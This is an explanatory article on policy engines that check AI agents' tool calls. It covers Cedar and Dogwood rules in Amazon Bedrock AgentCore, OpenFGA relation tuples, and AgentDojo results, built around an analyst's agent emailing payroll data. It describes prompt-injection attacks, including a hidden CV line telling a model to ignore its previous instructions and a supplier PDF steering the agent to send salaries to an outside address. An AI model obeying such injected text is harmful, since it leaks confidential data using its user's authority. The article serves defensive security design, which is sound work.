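# Deciding whether an AI agent's tool call is safe from who is acting, what data is involved and what the tool may do

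## What a safety check on a tool call needs to know

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, where the tools are functions such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. A mistaken or manipulated call can leak data or move money, so many systems put a policy engine between the agent and its tools. The policy engine runs outside the model, evaluates rules for each call, and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" hands the decision to a person. The rules use facts about the actor (the person or program on whose authority the agent makes the call), the class of the data, the permissions of the tool and, in newer systems, the events that led up to the call.

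### From request to action

A model cannot run a tool by itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the application gives the model a list of tools and the format of the arguments each one takes. The model can then respond with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either makes another request or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, and one of its code samples handles a `send_email` function with two arguments, `to` and `body`.

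For most tools, the call exists as text before it runs. The policy engine checks the call at that point, and it works however the model behaves. The exception is a tool that the model's provider runs on its own servers, as Anthropic does for web search and code execution, among others. The application normally sees those calls only after they have run.

### Dana's three requests

Dana is a finance analyst. Her agent has three tools: `read_file`, `open_attachment` and `send_email`. The company's payroll file is confidential, and only Dana and her colleague Omar may read it. Dana also has a PDF from a supplier. The PDF is untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written. Suppose the agent makes one of these requests:

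| | Request A | Request B | Request C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | `send_email` | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Actor | Dana, through her agent | Dana, through her agent | Dana, through her agent |
| What the agent has read | payroll file | payroll file and supplier's PDF | payroll file and supplier's PDF |
| Message | payroll summary | payroll summary | payroll summary |
| Recipient | Omar | Omar | an outside address |

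Allowing every `send_email` call would let the payroll figures leave the company in request C, but forbidding them all would stop Dana from sending Omar numbers he can already open. The arguments help a little with C, because the address is outside the company. But Dana presumably writes to suppliers often, and the engine can't tell from the text alone that this message contains salaries. The arguments don't help distinguish A from B, because they can be identical in both requests, which differ only in something the agent read earlier.

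Request A is fine and C is a leak. B is harder to judge. Omar is allowed to see everything in the payroll file, so nothing leaks, but the model had read the supplier's text when it wrote the message, and that text could have made it change a figure or add a line about a new bank account. Whether to block B is a judgment about risk, and the designs in the later sections do not all agree. The actor also matters, even though it is the same throughout the table. If an agent acting for someone in marketing tried to send Omar the same summary, it should have been blocked before it could open the file.

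In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) work through a nearly identical case, in which an agent reads a vendor's document and a sensitive internal file and then tries to send an email. They conclude that the call "cannot be classified from the tool name alone".

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The PDF is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to make it act for someone other than its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's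 system, only to a document that the system will process. Security people call this indirect prompt injection.

The title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data whatever it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from a run of tokens, with no inherent line between instructions and data. Training a model to prioritise its real instructions, or marking off the untrusted text, makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. David C therefore advises relying more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some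 party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would work for Dana, but her agent would lose access to the payroll file and the email tool as soon as it opened the PDF, so requests B and C would both fail.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a problem described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

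A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Adding conditions to the access rules did not go well at Tymshare, where the requirements for a program to open a file took fourteen boolean operators the last time Hardy wrote them down.

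Dana's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can read the payroll file and send email because Dana can. If the supplier's PDF contains an instruction to email a payroll summary to an outside address, a call that follows it serves the supplier's purpose using Dana's authority, and a check that looks up only Dana's permissions finds nothing wrong. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar attack between agents, in which a message from one gets another to misuse its privileges. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. They concede that this minimum is often not known in advance, so a working check has to rely on facts it can look up.

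### Roles, attributes and relations

In role-based access control, an administrator gives each user one or more roles based on their job, and each role carries permissions. According to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the model in 1992 and it became an American national standard in 2004. It spread because it spared administrators from maintaining access lists user by user. In Dana's office, the role "finance analyst" might carry permission to use `send_email`. All three requests come from that role, so a check based only on role would either allow them all or refuse them all.

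Attribute-based access control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it, decides whether to allow a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment against a policy. A rule for Dana's office could deny any email to an address outside the company if its content is confidential. This rule stops C and allows A and B, provided that the confidential content is labeled as such. Someone has labeled the payroll file, but the model has just written the summary, so the summary has no label unless the system copies the file's label to it.

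Relationship-based access control decides access by checking whether a chain of recorded relations links the actor to the resource. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, credits the term to Gates and gives one of the early formal models. In Fong's account, a role is a predicate on one user, R(u), and such predicates support little beyond boolean combinations, whereas relations between two users, R(u, v), can also be chained. Joining "friend" to "friend" gives "friend of a friend", and a policy can grant access to exactly those people. Fong's relations also depend on context, so a doctor who treats a patient in one case and only advises in another can have different access in each. *What is ReBAC?*, from the documentation of the open-source authorization engine OpenFGA, extends the idea from people to documents, folders and agents, so whether an agent may invoke a tool can depend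 on whether the user who delegated to it has access. In Dana's office, a "may read" relation links Omar to the payroll file, but no chain of relations links the outside address to it.

Relations suit the payroll file better than roles do. A role for reading it would have two members, and an office that created a role for every shared file would soon have more roles than staff. OpenFGA's documentation recommends attributes when the question is only about a property, such as whether a user's region is the EU.

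### The permission graph and the execution graph

Together, the recorded relations form a permission graph. Its nodes are people, agents, groups, tools and data, and its edges are facts like "Omar may read the payroll file" or "this agent acts for Dana". The graph changes when somebody joins a team or shares a folder, but not when an agent opens a PDF, so it is the same when requests A, B and C are made.

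The other graph starts empty with each run. An execution graph records which messages, tool results and calls may have influenced which others. Palumbo and colleagues define it through a relation they write as v ≺ v′, meaning that event v happened before event v′ and may have influenced it. The relation has three basic sources:

- If the same agent, tool or user produces v and later v′, then v ≺ v′.
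- If an agent receives a message before producing v′, the message comes before v′.
- A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before any later event that makes use of it.

Any ordering that follows from chaining these also counts. In request B, the agent receives the contents of the payroll file (event p) and the text of the PDF (event q) before it calls `send_email` (event s), so p ≺ s and q ≺ s. Request A differs in having no q, which could not be seen from the arguments.

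Deciding on C requires both graphs. The execution graph shows that the message may contain payroll data, and the permission graph shows that the recipient has no right to it. A system can also keep the history as labels that stay attached to the data, as the research systems FIDES and FLOWSH do.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, separates links that the software around the model can log, such as which call returned which document, from links that someone has to infer. Whether the PDF changed the email has to be inferred. One way to find out is to replay the run without the PDF and see whether the email changes, but that is hardly practical for a check that has to finish before the email is sent. A cautious system therefore treats possible influence as actual influence. Under a rule against any untrusted influence, request B would fail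 even if the PDF were a genuine invoice.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

Most of the designs in the following sections report results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated applications in four domains, filled with dummy data. It has two kinds of task. A user task is something a legitimate user might want, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same domain, which gave 629 attacked cases in the first version.

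| Domain | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attacked cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The attack text goes into places an outsider could realistically write to, such as the body of an incoming email. The standard "Important message" attack addresses the model and the user by name and instructs the agent to do another task before the original one. When the run ends, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated applications to see whether the money was transferred or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as a judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

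The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Papers report it without attacks ("benign utility") or with them ("utility under attack"), where a run counts only if the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effects. Neither number is very informative alone. A policy engine that refused every call would have an attack success rate of zero, but the agent would complete almost no user tasks.

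In one of the original experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter, in which the model picks the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted content and loses access to the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker needs to write or send something. But in 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Request C is similar, because Dana's agent needs `send_email` for its legitimate work.

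The benchmark dates from 2024, and the original paper's scores are for models from that year. The test has changed since then. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version, fixed bugs, dropped some low-quality tasks and added new ones on mass data theft. Most of these changes later went into the main version. *AgentDojo-Inspect* also has its own terminal environment.

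Even when the tasks are the same, where the attack text enters can change the result. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and put identical attack text in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. The ranking reversed for 35 of the 78 pairs of models. A few models accounted for the big jumps, and for the median model, testing outputs alone understated the worse of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points. Still, if two papers report attack success rates of 2% and 5% for different defences, using different models and versions of the tasks, those rates do not show which defence is better. It is more reliable to compare the same agent with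 and without the defence within a single paper.

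## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: rules on a single call

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for building and running agents. Its policy feature is a commercial form of attribute-based access control. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a gateway intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools, and a policy engine evaluates each request before the tool runs. Agents find and call the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

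The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS released in 2023. A Cedar rule applies to one call at a time and does not depend on what the agent did earlier. In 2026 AWS added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls.

### Why the rules sit outside the model

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for treating the model as untrusted and controlling its tool calls at the point where other software runs them. AWS finds the alternatives unsatisfactory. A fixed workflow is predictable but gives up most of the reason for using an agent, and asking a person to approve everything leads to approval fatigue. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust, but an organisation with many tools ends up with security logic that is scattered and hard to audit.

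A gateway only controls the calls that pass through it. If Dana's agent could also run code with its own internet connection, it could send the payroll summary that way and no rule would apply.

It would be simpler to put the rules in the prompt. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well that works. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools from services such as Stripe and GitHub, tagged each with a domain such as payments or analytics, and wrote 200 tasks meant to tempt an agent into using a tool from a forbidden domain. In one of them, an analytics agent gets a message from someone who claims to be the CFO and wants an urgent $5,000 refund. Three models did every task under three conditions:

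- **No guidance:** the model saw all the available tools from both domains, between 71 and 182 of them.
- **Rules in the prompt:** the model saw the same tools, with a prompt that named the permitted ones and forbade the rest.
- **Rules in a proxy:** a program between the model and the tools looked up the agent's role and passed on only the permitted tools.

The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

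| Model | No guidance | Rules in the prompt | Rules in a proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't pick a tool from a list that doesn't contain it, and the proxy checks again at the time of the call in case the model makes up the name of a hidden tool. The prompt results are more informative. Haiku still chose a forbidden tool in 22% of the tasks where someone claimed special authority.

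The experiment probably makes prompting look worse than it is, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every task. In a follow-up, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Guided only by the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of these, but Llama made no call in only 13%. Two of the three models are small open ones from 2024, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The better argument for the proxy is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so an operator doesn't have to test how well each new model follows the prompt.

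The proxy added little delay, with a median processing time of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine. On 140 harmless tasks, moving the rules from the prompt to the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused no permitted calls. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools the models could see.

When an agent asks for the list of tools, AgentCore's gateway also leaves out any that the current rules would always deny. Like the tool filter tested on AgentDojo, this can't stop request C, which uses a tool that the agent needs.

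### One refund, step by step

AWS's documentation uses a refund as its running example. In AWS's *Policy Overview*, the request goes through four steps:

1. The caller presents a token, which contains claims about the user from whatever system handles logins. This one gives the user ID `user-123`, the username `refund-agent` and the role `admin`.
2. The model asks to run `process_refund` on order 12345 for an amount of 450.
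3. The gateway intercepts the call and builds a Cedar request. The user ID becomes the principal, which is Cedar's term for the actor, and the claims become tags on the principal. The tool name becomes the action, the gateway itself is the resource, and the arguments go into the context.
4. Cedar evaluates the rules against this request and returns "allow" or "deny".

The rule in that example lets the user `refund-agent` make refunds below $500, so the request passes. The launch announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, has a stricter version:

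| Part of the rule | What it requires | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | a user who logged in with OAuth, a common login standard | the token |
| Action | `process_refund` | the model, which names the tool |
| Resource | one particular gateway | the gateway |
| Role tag | present, and equal to `refund-agent` | the token |
| Amount | below 200 | the model, which writes the argument |

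The same request fails two of this rule's conditions, because the amount is too high and the role is `admin`. Cedar only compares the text of the role, so an admin can't make refunds unless another rule allows it.

As AWS points out, the model can't alter the claims in the token, but it writes the arguments. This is harmless for the amount, because if the model writes 150, the tool refunds $150, so the limit holds for that call. But the agent could still make the same $150 refund three times, and the rule doesn't check whose order it is or what the customer paid.

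The name `refund-agent` suggests that the agent has its own account. If Dana's agent uses Dana's token instead, the rules can't distinguish the agent from Dana unless the token has a claim that does. The engine also doesn't check whether the caller is entitled to use the token.

### How the rules combine

Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every matching `permit` rule. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, rules don't refer to one another, so Cedar can evaluate them in any order. An administrator can therefore add a `forbid` rule without reading the existing rules, and no later `permit` rule can undo it. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a `forbid` rule with no conditions, which an administrator can use to shut off every tool in an emergency.

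AWS has also verified the engine that applies these principles. *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) describes how AWS made a formal model of the engine, used automated reasoning to prove safety and correctness properties of the model, and then tested whether the real program, written in Rust, matched it. The proofs therefore apply to the running code only as far as those tests show that it matches the model.

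A separate tool, Cedar Analysis, checks the rules that customers write for mistakes. It converts each rule into a logical formula, which is feasible because Cedar has no loops or stored state. One of AWS's examples is a rule that can never allow anything because it requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, presumably a mistake for Gold or Platinum.

The tool can also compare two versions of a rule set. In another example, a discount rule makes an exception for limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 units. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though it adds a condition, because it allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused.

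### Rules drafted from plain English

Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model write the Cedar code. AgentCore first checks the draft against a schema that it generates from the tools' descriptions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and its findings guide the corrections. When an administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together and rejects the set if they conflict. AgentCore also has a log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions but blocks nothing.

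These checks find rules that make no logical sense. They are much less useful for finding a sensible rule that differs slightly from what the administrator wanted. In one example in its documentation, AWS states that refunds must be $500 or less but implements the requirement with `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. No logical check on the code alone would catch this error, because a limit just below $500 also makes sense.

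AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises administrators to leave less room for interpretation. "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" gives the drafting model no testable condition, and "A or B and C" can be read two ways.

### What a rule can refer to

Dana's payroll file is confidential, but a rule can use that fact only indirectly. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource in a rule is always a gateway, never a file or a record. Rule authors also can't define new entity types, so they can't create one for the payroll file and give it a data class. The principal has an ID and, with OAuth logins, tags. The context contains the arguments of the current call and, according to AWS's more recent *Policy authoring guide*, the time.

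A tool call could include the data's sensitivity as an argument. AWS gives the example of a rule forbidding a user to view results when the `sensitivity` argument is "high". This works if the tool uses the argument to choose which results to return, because a model that writes "low" will then get low-sensitivity results. If the argument merely describes the data, the model could mislabel it, either by mistake or because of injected text.

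A filename is more reliable, since the tool opens whatever file the model names. A rule could allow `read_file` on the payroll file only when the agent is acting for Dana or Omar. But it would miss a copy saved under a different name.

A claim in the token is harder to tamper with, but it describes the user. In one setup, AWS copies each user's department into the token, so a rule could reserve a payroll tool for finance. The department claim wouldn't help with the email, because the token can't show what the agent has since put in a message.

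The remaining option is to add code. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes an interceptor, a custom function that changes the request before Cedar evaluates it. This interceptor checks which tools the user's organisation may use and issues a new token with narrower claims. The database then applies its own row and column restrictions. A company could write an interceptor that looks up a file's class, but it would have to make sure the code was correct, because Cedar Analysis examines only the rules.

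Since June 2026, rules can also use the results of automatic scans for prompt injection and sensitive information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only if the scan finds no account numbers in the text. That rule might catch a payroll summary with bank details, but it would miss a sentence about average salaries, which contains no account number. The scan looks for kinds of text and has no access to the class the company gave the source file.

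### Dogwood and the history of a session

Dogwood removes some of these limits by letting rules refer to earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. Dogwood adds a clause that begins `when temporal`. The engine records a "request" event when it authorizes a call, a "response" event when the tool succeeds, and an "error" event when the engine refuses the call or the tool fails. A rule can require that an event happened within a given period, count events, or add up their arguments.

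In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money only to an account it looked up in the past hour, so it can't send money to an account number it made up. A running total would also deal with the repeated $150 refunds.

Such rules are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ describes an agent that makes three $2,000 transfers at the same time, under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no responses have arrived yet, while one that adds up requests blocks the third. Cedar's automated analysis tools can't catch this mistake because they don't work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

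The history covers a single session, and the calling application decides when a session begins. Starting a new one resets every count, so AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a rate limit applies only within a session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway ties each session to the caller's login, so two users who send the same session ID still have separate histories.

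When an administrator changes the temporal rules, all open sessions end, and AWS tells applications to start a new session and send the request again. If Dana's agent had already read the payroll file, the new session would have no record of that, but the figures could still be in the model's conversation. The application would also need to clear the conversation.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a similar attribute model. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments, the target address and the session history. AgentGuard can also send a call to a person for review, whereas AgentCore's rules can only allow or deny it. Luo and colleagues say that adding AgentGuard to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code, but they report no evaluation of how well it stops attacks.

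### Dana's requests under these rules

Suppose Dana's company routes all three of her agent's tools through an AgentCore gateway. The company could try any of the following rules, though the last two need Dogwood.

| Rule | A (to Omar) | B (to Omar, after the PDF) | C (to an outside address, after the PDF) | Legitimate work it also blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance analysts may send email | allow | allow | allow | email from other staff |
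| Email may only go to company addresses | allow | allow | deny | all email to suppliers |
| No outside email after reading the payroll file | allow | allow | deny | harmless outside email later in the session |
| No email after opening an attachment | allow | deny | deny | all email after any attachment |

A recipient rule can stop C, but it would also block an ordinary question to a supplier, because the engine can't detect whether a message contains payroll data. The company could list approved outside addresses instead. But if the supplier's address were on the list, the rule would let the agent follow an instruction in a PDF to send the payroll summary there.

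Even the simple version needs care, because Cedar has no regular expressions, only a `*` wildcard (AWS, *Limitations*). The pattern `*@company.example` matches any text that ends in the company's domain. If the email tool accepts several recipients separated by commas, an outside address followed by Omar's would match.

The payroll rule is more precise. It closely resembles one of AWS's examples, in which a healthcare agent can't contact external services once it has opened a patient's record. For Dana's office, and with the gateway's identifier shortened, it might look like this:

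```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Office___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Office___read_file"::request{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.path: "payroll.xlsx"
  }
}
unless { context.input.to like "*@company.example" };
```

The rule uses the request event because AgentCore records the response shortly after the tool finishes, and a fast agent might send its email before that record exists. For 24 hours, the longest window AgentCore allows, Dana's agent can't email any supplier in the same session, even about something unrelated to payroll. The history shows that the agent read the file before it wrote the message, but not whether the message includes anything from the file.

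Dogwood can also distinguish A from B, which plain Cedar can't do when the arguments are identical. But a rule that blocks all email after any attachment would be crude. It would stop Dana's agent from forwarding a question about an invoice to Omar, and it would treat a PDF from a colleague like one from a stranger unless something in the recorded call identified the sender.

None of the rules that allow A checks whether Omar may read the payroll file. The two that mention company addresses would let the agent send the same summary to anyone in marketing. An administrator could fix this by adding Omar's address to the payroll rule, but would then have to remember to remove it if Omar changed jobs.

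## OpenFGA: permissions as a graph of relations

A company can use a permission graph to record that Omar may view the payroll file, instead of listing his address in a rule. Any check can then look up that permission. OpenFGA keeps such a graph, and its developers have published permission models for agents. OpenFGA's design comes from Zanzibar, the system that handles permissions for Google Drive, YouTube, Calendar and hundreds of other Google services.

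### Relation tuples and the search for a path

Zanzibar stores permissions as relation tuples, which Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, write as `object#relation@user`. The user can be one person or a userset, meaning everyone who has a certain relation to another object. If Dana's company had a group for the people who may read the payroll file, it would need three tuples:

```
document:payroll#viewer@group:payroll-readers#member
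group:payroll-readers#member@user:dana
group:payroll-readers#member@user:omar
```

The first tuple makes every member of the group a viewer of the file. The other two put Dana and Omar in the group.

To check whether a user U has a relation to an object, Zanzibar looks for a tuple that names U directly. It also looks at any usersets in the object's tuples and checks whether U belongs to one of them, which may lead to further usersets. With the symbols for "there exists" (∃) and "or" (∨), the definition is:

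```
CHECK(U, object#relation) =
    ∃ tuple object#relation@U
  ∨ ∃ tuple object#relation@U′, where U′ = object′#relation′
                                and CHECK(U, U′)
```

Omar counts as a viewer of the payroll file because the first tuple leads from the file to the group and the third leads from the group to Omar, even though no tuple names him as a viewer. No path leads from the file to the supplier's address.

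Applications can also define rules that derive one relation from another, so they don't have to store a tuple for each derived relation. One rule might make every editor of a document a viewer. Another might follow the link from a document to its folder and let the folder's viewers see the document. Rules can combine sets of users by union, intersection or exclusion.

At the time of the 2019 paper, Zanzibar held more than 2 trillion tuples and answered over 10 million queries a second. During one week in December 2018, the median time for most permission checks peaked at about 3 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile at about 20. Following links one at a time was too slow for deeply nested groups, so Google built a separate index that computes those paths in advance. OpenFGA runs on a smaller scale, but it reports that one user, Read AI, has over 5 billion tuples and gets 99% of its answers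 within 20 milliseconds. This delay is small compared with the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

### Permissions for one task

In OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, an agent starts with no permissions. When a task begins, the application writes tuples for the tools the task needs, and deletes those tuples when the task ends. The permissions are tied to the task, so the same agent can have different permissions for different tasks.

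A tuple can cover a whole tool or a single "tool resource", such as one Slack channel. The model has several further options:

- **Session:** if the user chooses "allow this for this session", one tuple covers every task in the session. "Always allow this" creates a tuple for all of the agent's tasks, across sessions.
- **Expiry:** a tuple can carry a start time and a duration, such as 10 minutes.
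- **Call count:** a tuple can cap the number of calls. OpenFGA doesn't do the counting, so the application has to supply the current number with each check.
- **Agent binding:** a rule can require that the agent making the call is the one assigned to the task. Another agent that presents the same task ID then fails the check.

Sub-agents also start with nothing. The application can either assign them the existing task or create a new task with fewer permissions.

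An agent can also have lasting permissions, which limit what it may do in general. In OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, one tuple makes a triage bot a member of a software project. The bot can then read every issue in that project but can't delete issues it didn't report.

### Tracing one check

Suppose Dana asks her agent to read the payroll file and the supplier's PDF, then email Omar a summary. The application might store these tuples:

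| User | Relation | Object | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `group:payroll-readers#member` | `viewer` | `document:payroll` | The group may view the payroll file |
| `user:dana` | `member` | `group:payroll-readers` | Dana is in the group |
| `user:omar` | `member` | `group:payroll-readers` | Omar is in the group |
| `user:dana` | `initiator` | `task:17` | Dana started this task |
| `task:17` | `task` | `agent:dana-assistant` | Dana's agent has this task |
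| `task:17` | `can_call` | `tool_resource:read_file/payroll` | The task may read the payroll file for 10 minutes |
| `task:17` | `can_call` | `tool_resource:open_attachment/supplier-pdf` | The task may open the PDF for 10 minutes |
| `task:17` | `can_call` | `tool:send_email` | The task may send email for 10 minutes |

The first three tuples last until someone changes them, while the others exist only for this task. The `initiator` relation follows an example from the identity company Auth0, in which a user named Carla starts a scheduling task.

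With expiry and agent binding, the rule for using a tool or a tool resource is:

```
define can_call: [task with expiration] and task from calling_agent
```

The part before `and` requires an unexpired tuple that grants the task this permission. The part after it requires that the task belong to the agent making the call. When the model asks to read the payroll file, the check goes like this:

1. The application holds the call and looks up the task, the agent and the user in its own records. The model can't alter these.
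2. The application asks OpenFGA whether Dana is a viewer of `document:payroll`. OpenFGA follows the tuple for the group, finds Dana among its members and returns true.
3. The application asks whether task 17 has the `can_call` relation to `tool_resource:read_file/payroll`. It includes the current time and a contextual tuple that names `agent:dana-assistant` as the calling agent. As OpenFGA's *Contextual Tuples* explains, this kind of tuple applies to a single request, and OpenFGA doesn't store it.
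4. OpenFGA finds the task's permission and confirms that the 10 minutes have not run out.
5. OpenFGA follows `calling_agent` to Dana's agent and finds task 17 there. Both parts of the rule hold, so it returns true.
6. Both answers are true, so the application runs `read_file`.

The application needs both answers. An agent working for someone in marketing would fail at step 2 even if its task had permission to use the tool. Dana's own agent would fail at step 4 if it tried to open the payroll file during an unrelated task. But OpenFGA would not warn a developer who forgot to write step 2.

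Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, avoid this problem by building the user's permission into the agent's. In their OpenFGA model, an agent may view a file only if three things are true:

- Some person may view the file.
- A chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, possibly through other agents.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the file, such as a department.

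Ibrahim and Li prove that their model never gives an agent access without all three if the existing permissions meet certain conditions. Deleting a delegation therefore cuts off every agent that depended on that delegation, unless another chain still reaches it. VERA, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), deliberately keeps a shared agent's access while at least one independent path remains. This makes sense when two managers use the same agent, but an administrator who deletes one tuple can't assume that the agent has lost access.

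In a test with about 786,000 artificial tuples modelled on Google Drive, the additions raised the median time for a check from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled, so some checks were much slower.

Ibrahim and Li also argue that prompt injection can't expand what an agent may do. In their example, a design document contains an instruction to push code to production, but the agent that reads it has no access to the code repository. Dana's agent is more vulnerable because its task legitimately includes both permissions the attacker needs.

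### What the email contains

The tuples in the table allow task 17 to send all three emails. One improvement would be to replace the permission for `send_email` with one for `tool_resource:send_email/omar`. Request C would then fail whatever the message contained.

This requires someone to choose the recipient before the task starts. Dana named Omar in her request, but she could have asked the agent to "deal with this month's invoices". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about "summarize and send the report", which states a goal without limiting the files, recipients or time. Something has to turn the goal into tuples. In *From Scopes To Intent*, slides for a 2026 conference, Hingnikar and Aguiar say that inferring intent "IS NOT a solved problem". Both work at Okta, and Aguiar works on OpenFGA itself. If a language model writes the tuples and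 makes them too broad, OpenFGA will enforce them as written.

The application could instead check whether the recipient may view the payroll file. Omar may view it, so A and B pass, but C fails because the outside address may not. The check would also block an email to someone in marketing, and it would block emails to Omar as soon as he left the group. But the permission graph doesn't connect the email's text to `document:payroll`, so the check also needs an execution graph or some other record of what went into the message. If that record leaves out the payroll file, the application won't run the check.

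An email can also have several sources. An OpenFGA rule that derives the email's permitted recipients from the viewers of its sources accepts anyone who may view *at least one* of them. A summary of the payroll file and the staff handbook could then go to anyone who may read the handbook, even if they may not read the payroll file. The application should instead check each source separately and require every check to pass. Even then, a combination of sources can reveal something that none of them reveals alone, as *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) points out.

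| What the application checks | A (to Omar) | B (to Omar, after the PDF) | C (to an outside address, after the PDF) | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task may send email | allow | allow | allow | a tuple for the tool |
| The task may send email to this recipient | allow | allow | deny | the recipient's name before the task starts |
| The recipient may view the payroll file | allow | allow | deny | a record that the message contains payroll data |

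None of these checks distinguishes A from B, because the permission graph is the same for both. Listing the PDF as a source wouldn't help either, because Omar may well have permission to view it whether or not its contents are trustworthy.

### When permissions change

Suppose Omar moves to another department and Dana removes him from the payroll group. Dana then adds next year's salaries to the file. If a server with an older copy of the permissions handles Omar's next request, it will let him see the new salaries. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It matters for Zanzibar because Google keeps copies of the tuples in more than 30 locations.

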